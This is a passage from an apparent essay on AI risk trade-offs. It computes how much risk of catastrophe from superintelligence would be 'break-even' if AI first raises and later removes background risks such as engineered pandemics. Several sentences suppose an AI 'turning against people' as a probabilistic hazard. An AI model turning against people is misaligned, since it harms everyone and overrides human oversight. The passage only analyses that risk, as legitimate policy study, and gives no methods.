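AI could make the world more dangerous for a while before eventually making it safer. Attackers can use a new tool as soon as they get it, while defenders may first have to test vaccines, pass laws and persuade every DNA synthesis company to screen its orders.

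Forecasters have predicted a pattern like this for engineered pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates yearly rates from the 2022 tournament's forecasts of pandemics that would kill more than 1% of people. Both experts and superforecasters expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to be higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030, then to decline in the long run. The experts expected the risk to nearly double. The forecasters were thinking about technology in general, not only AI.

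To see what a temporary rise does to the break-even AI risk, suppose that the background risk without AI is 0.1% a year, which adds up to a total hazard of 0.1 over a century. If AI removed all of it on arrival, the break-even AI risk would be 9.5%. Now suppose that AI first raises the background risk to 0.5% a year for ten years and only then removes it. The total hazard with AI is 10 × 0.005, or 0.05, so

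break-even AI risk = 1 − exp(−(0.10 − 0.05)) = 4.9%

The ten bad years cut the acceptable AI risk almost in half. The table shows other cases in which AI removes all background risk after the first ten years.

| Background risk during the first ten years with AI | Break-even over 100 years | Break-even over 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 0.1% a year (unchanged) | 8.6% | 17.3% |
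| 0.3% a year | 6.8% | 15.6% |
| 0.5% a year | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| 1% a year | 0% | 9.5% |

In the last row, ten years with AI are as dangerous as a century without it, so even an AI that could never turn against people would bring no benefit over a hundred years. If the risk during that decade were 0.5% a year, such an AI would take 50 years to make up for the extra danger, and one with a 10% risk of turning against people would take about 155 years. The temporary rise in risk therefore matters a lot to anyone who cares mainly about the next few decades.

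A fivefold rise in the whole background risk is probably too pessimistic, because the experts' fivefold increase was only for epidemics. If the hazard from engineered pandemics rose fivefold for ten years and nothing else changed, the total background risk would rise from 0.1% to about 0.23% a year. The break-even over a century would then be 7.4%. With the safeguards that the experts considered, which held the increase to about a third, the break-even would be 8.5%. Both figures assume that existential pandemics become more likely in the same proportion as smaller ones, and nobody knows whether that is true.

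It also matters which AI raises the background risk. If a superintelligence would raise it, the extra danger counts against building one. If existing models raise it, the danger is there whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence, so it belongs on both sides of the comparison. It could even favor building one. Suppose existing AI has raised the background risk to 0.5% a year, and the risk would stay there unless a superintelligence ended it, which would take ten years. The break-even AI risk over a century would then be 36%.

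That would mean accepting a very large risk from one AI to escape the damage done by another. It makes sense only if nothing safer would bring the background risk back down. For epidemics, the experts thought that safeguards on models and DNA orders would reverse most of the increase.
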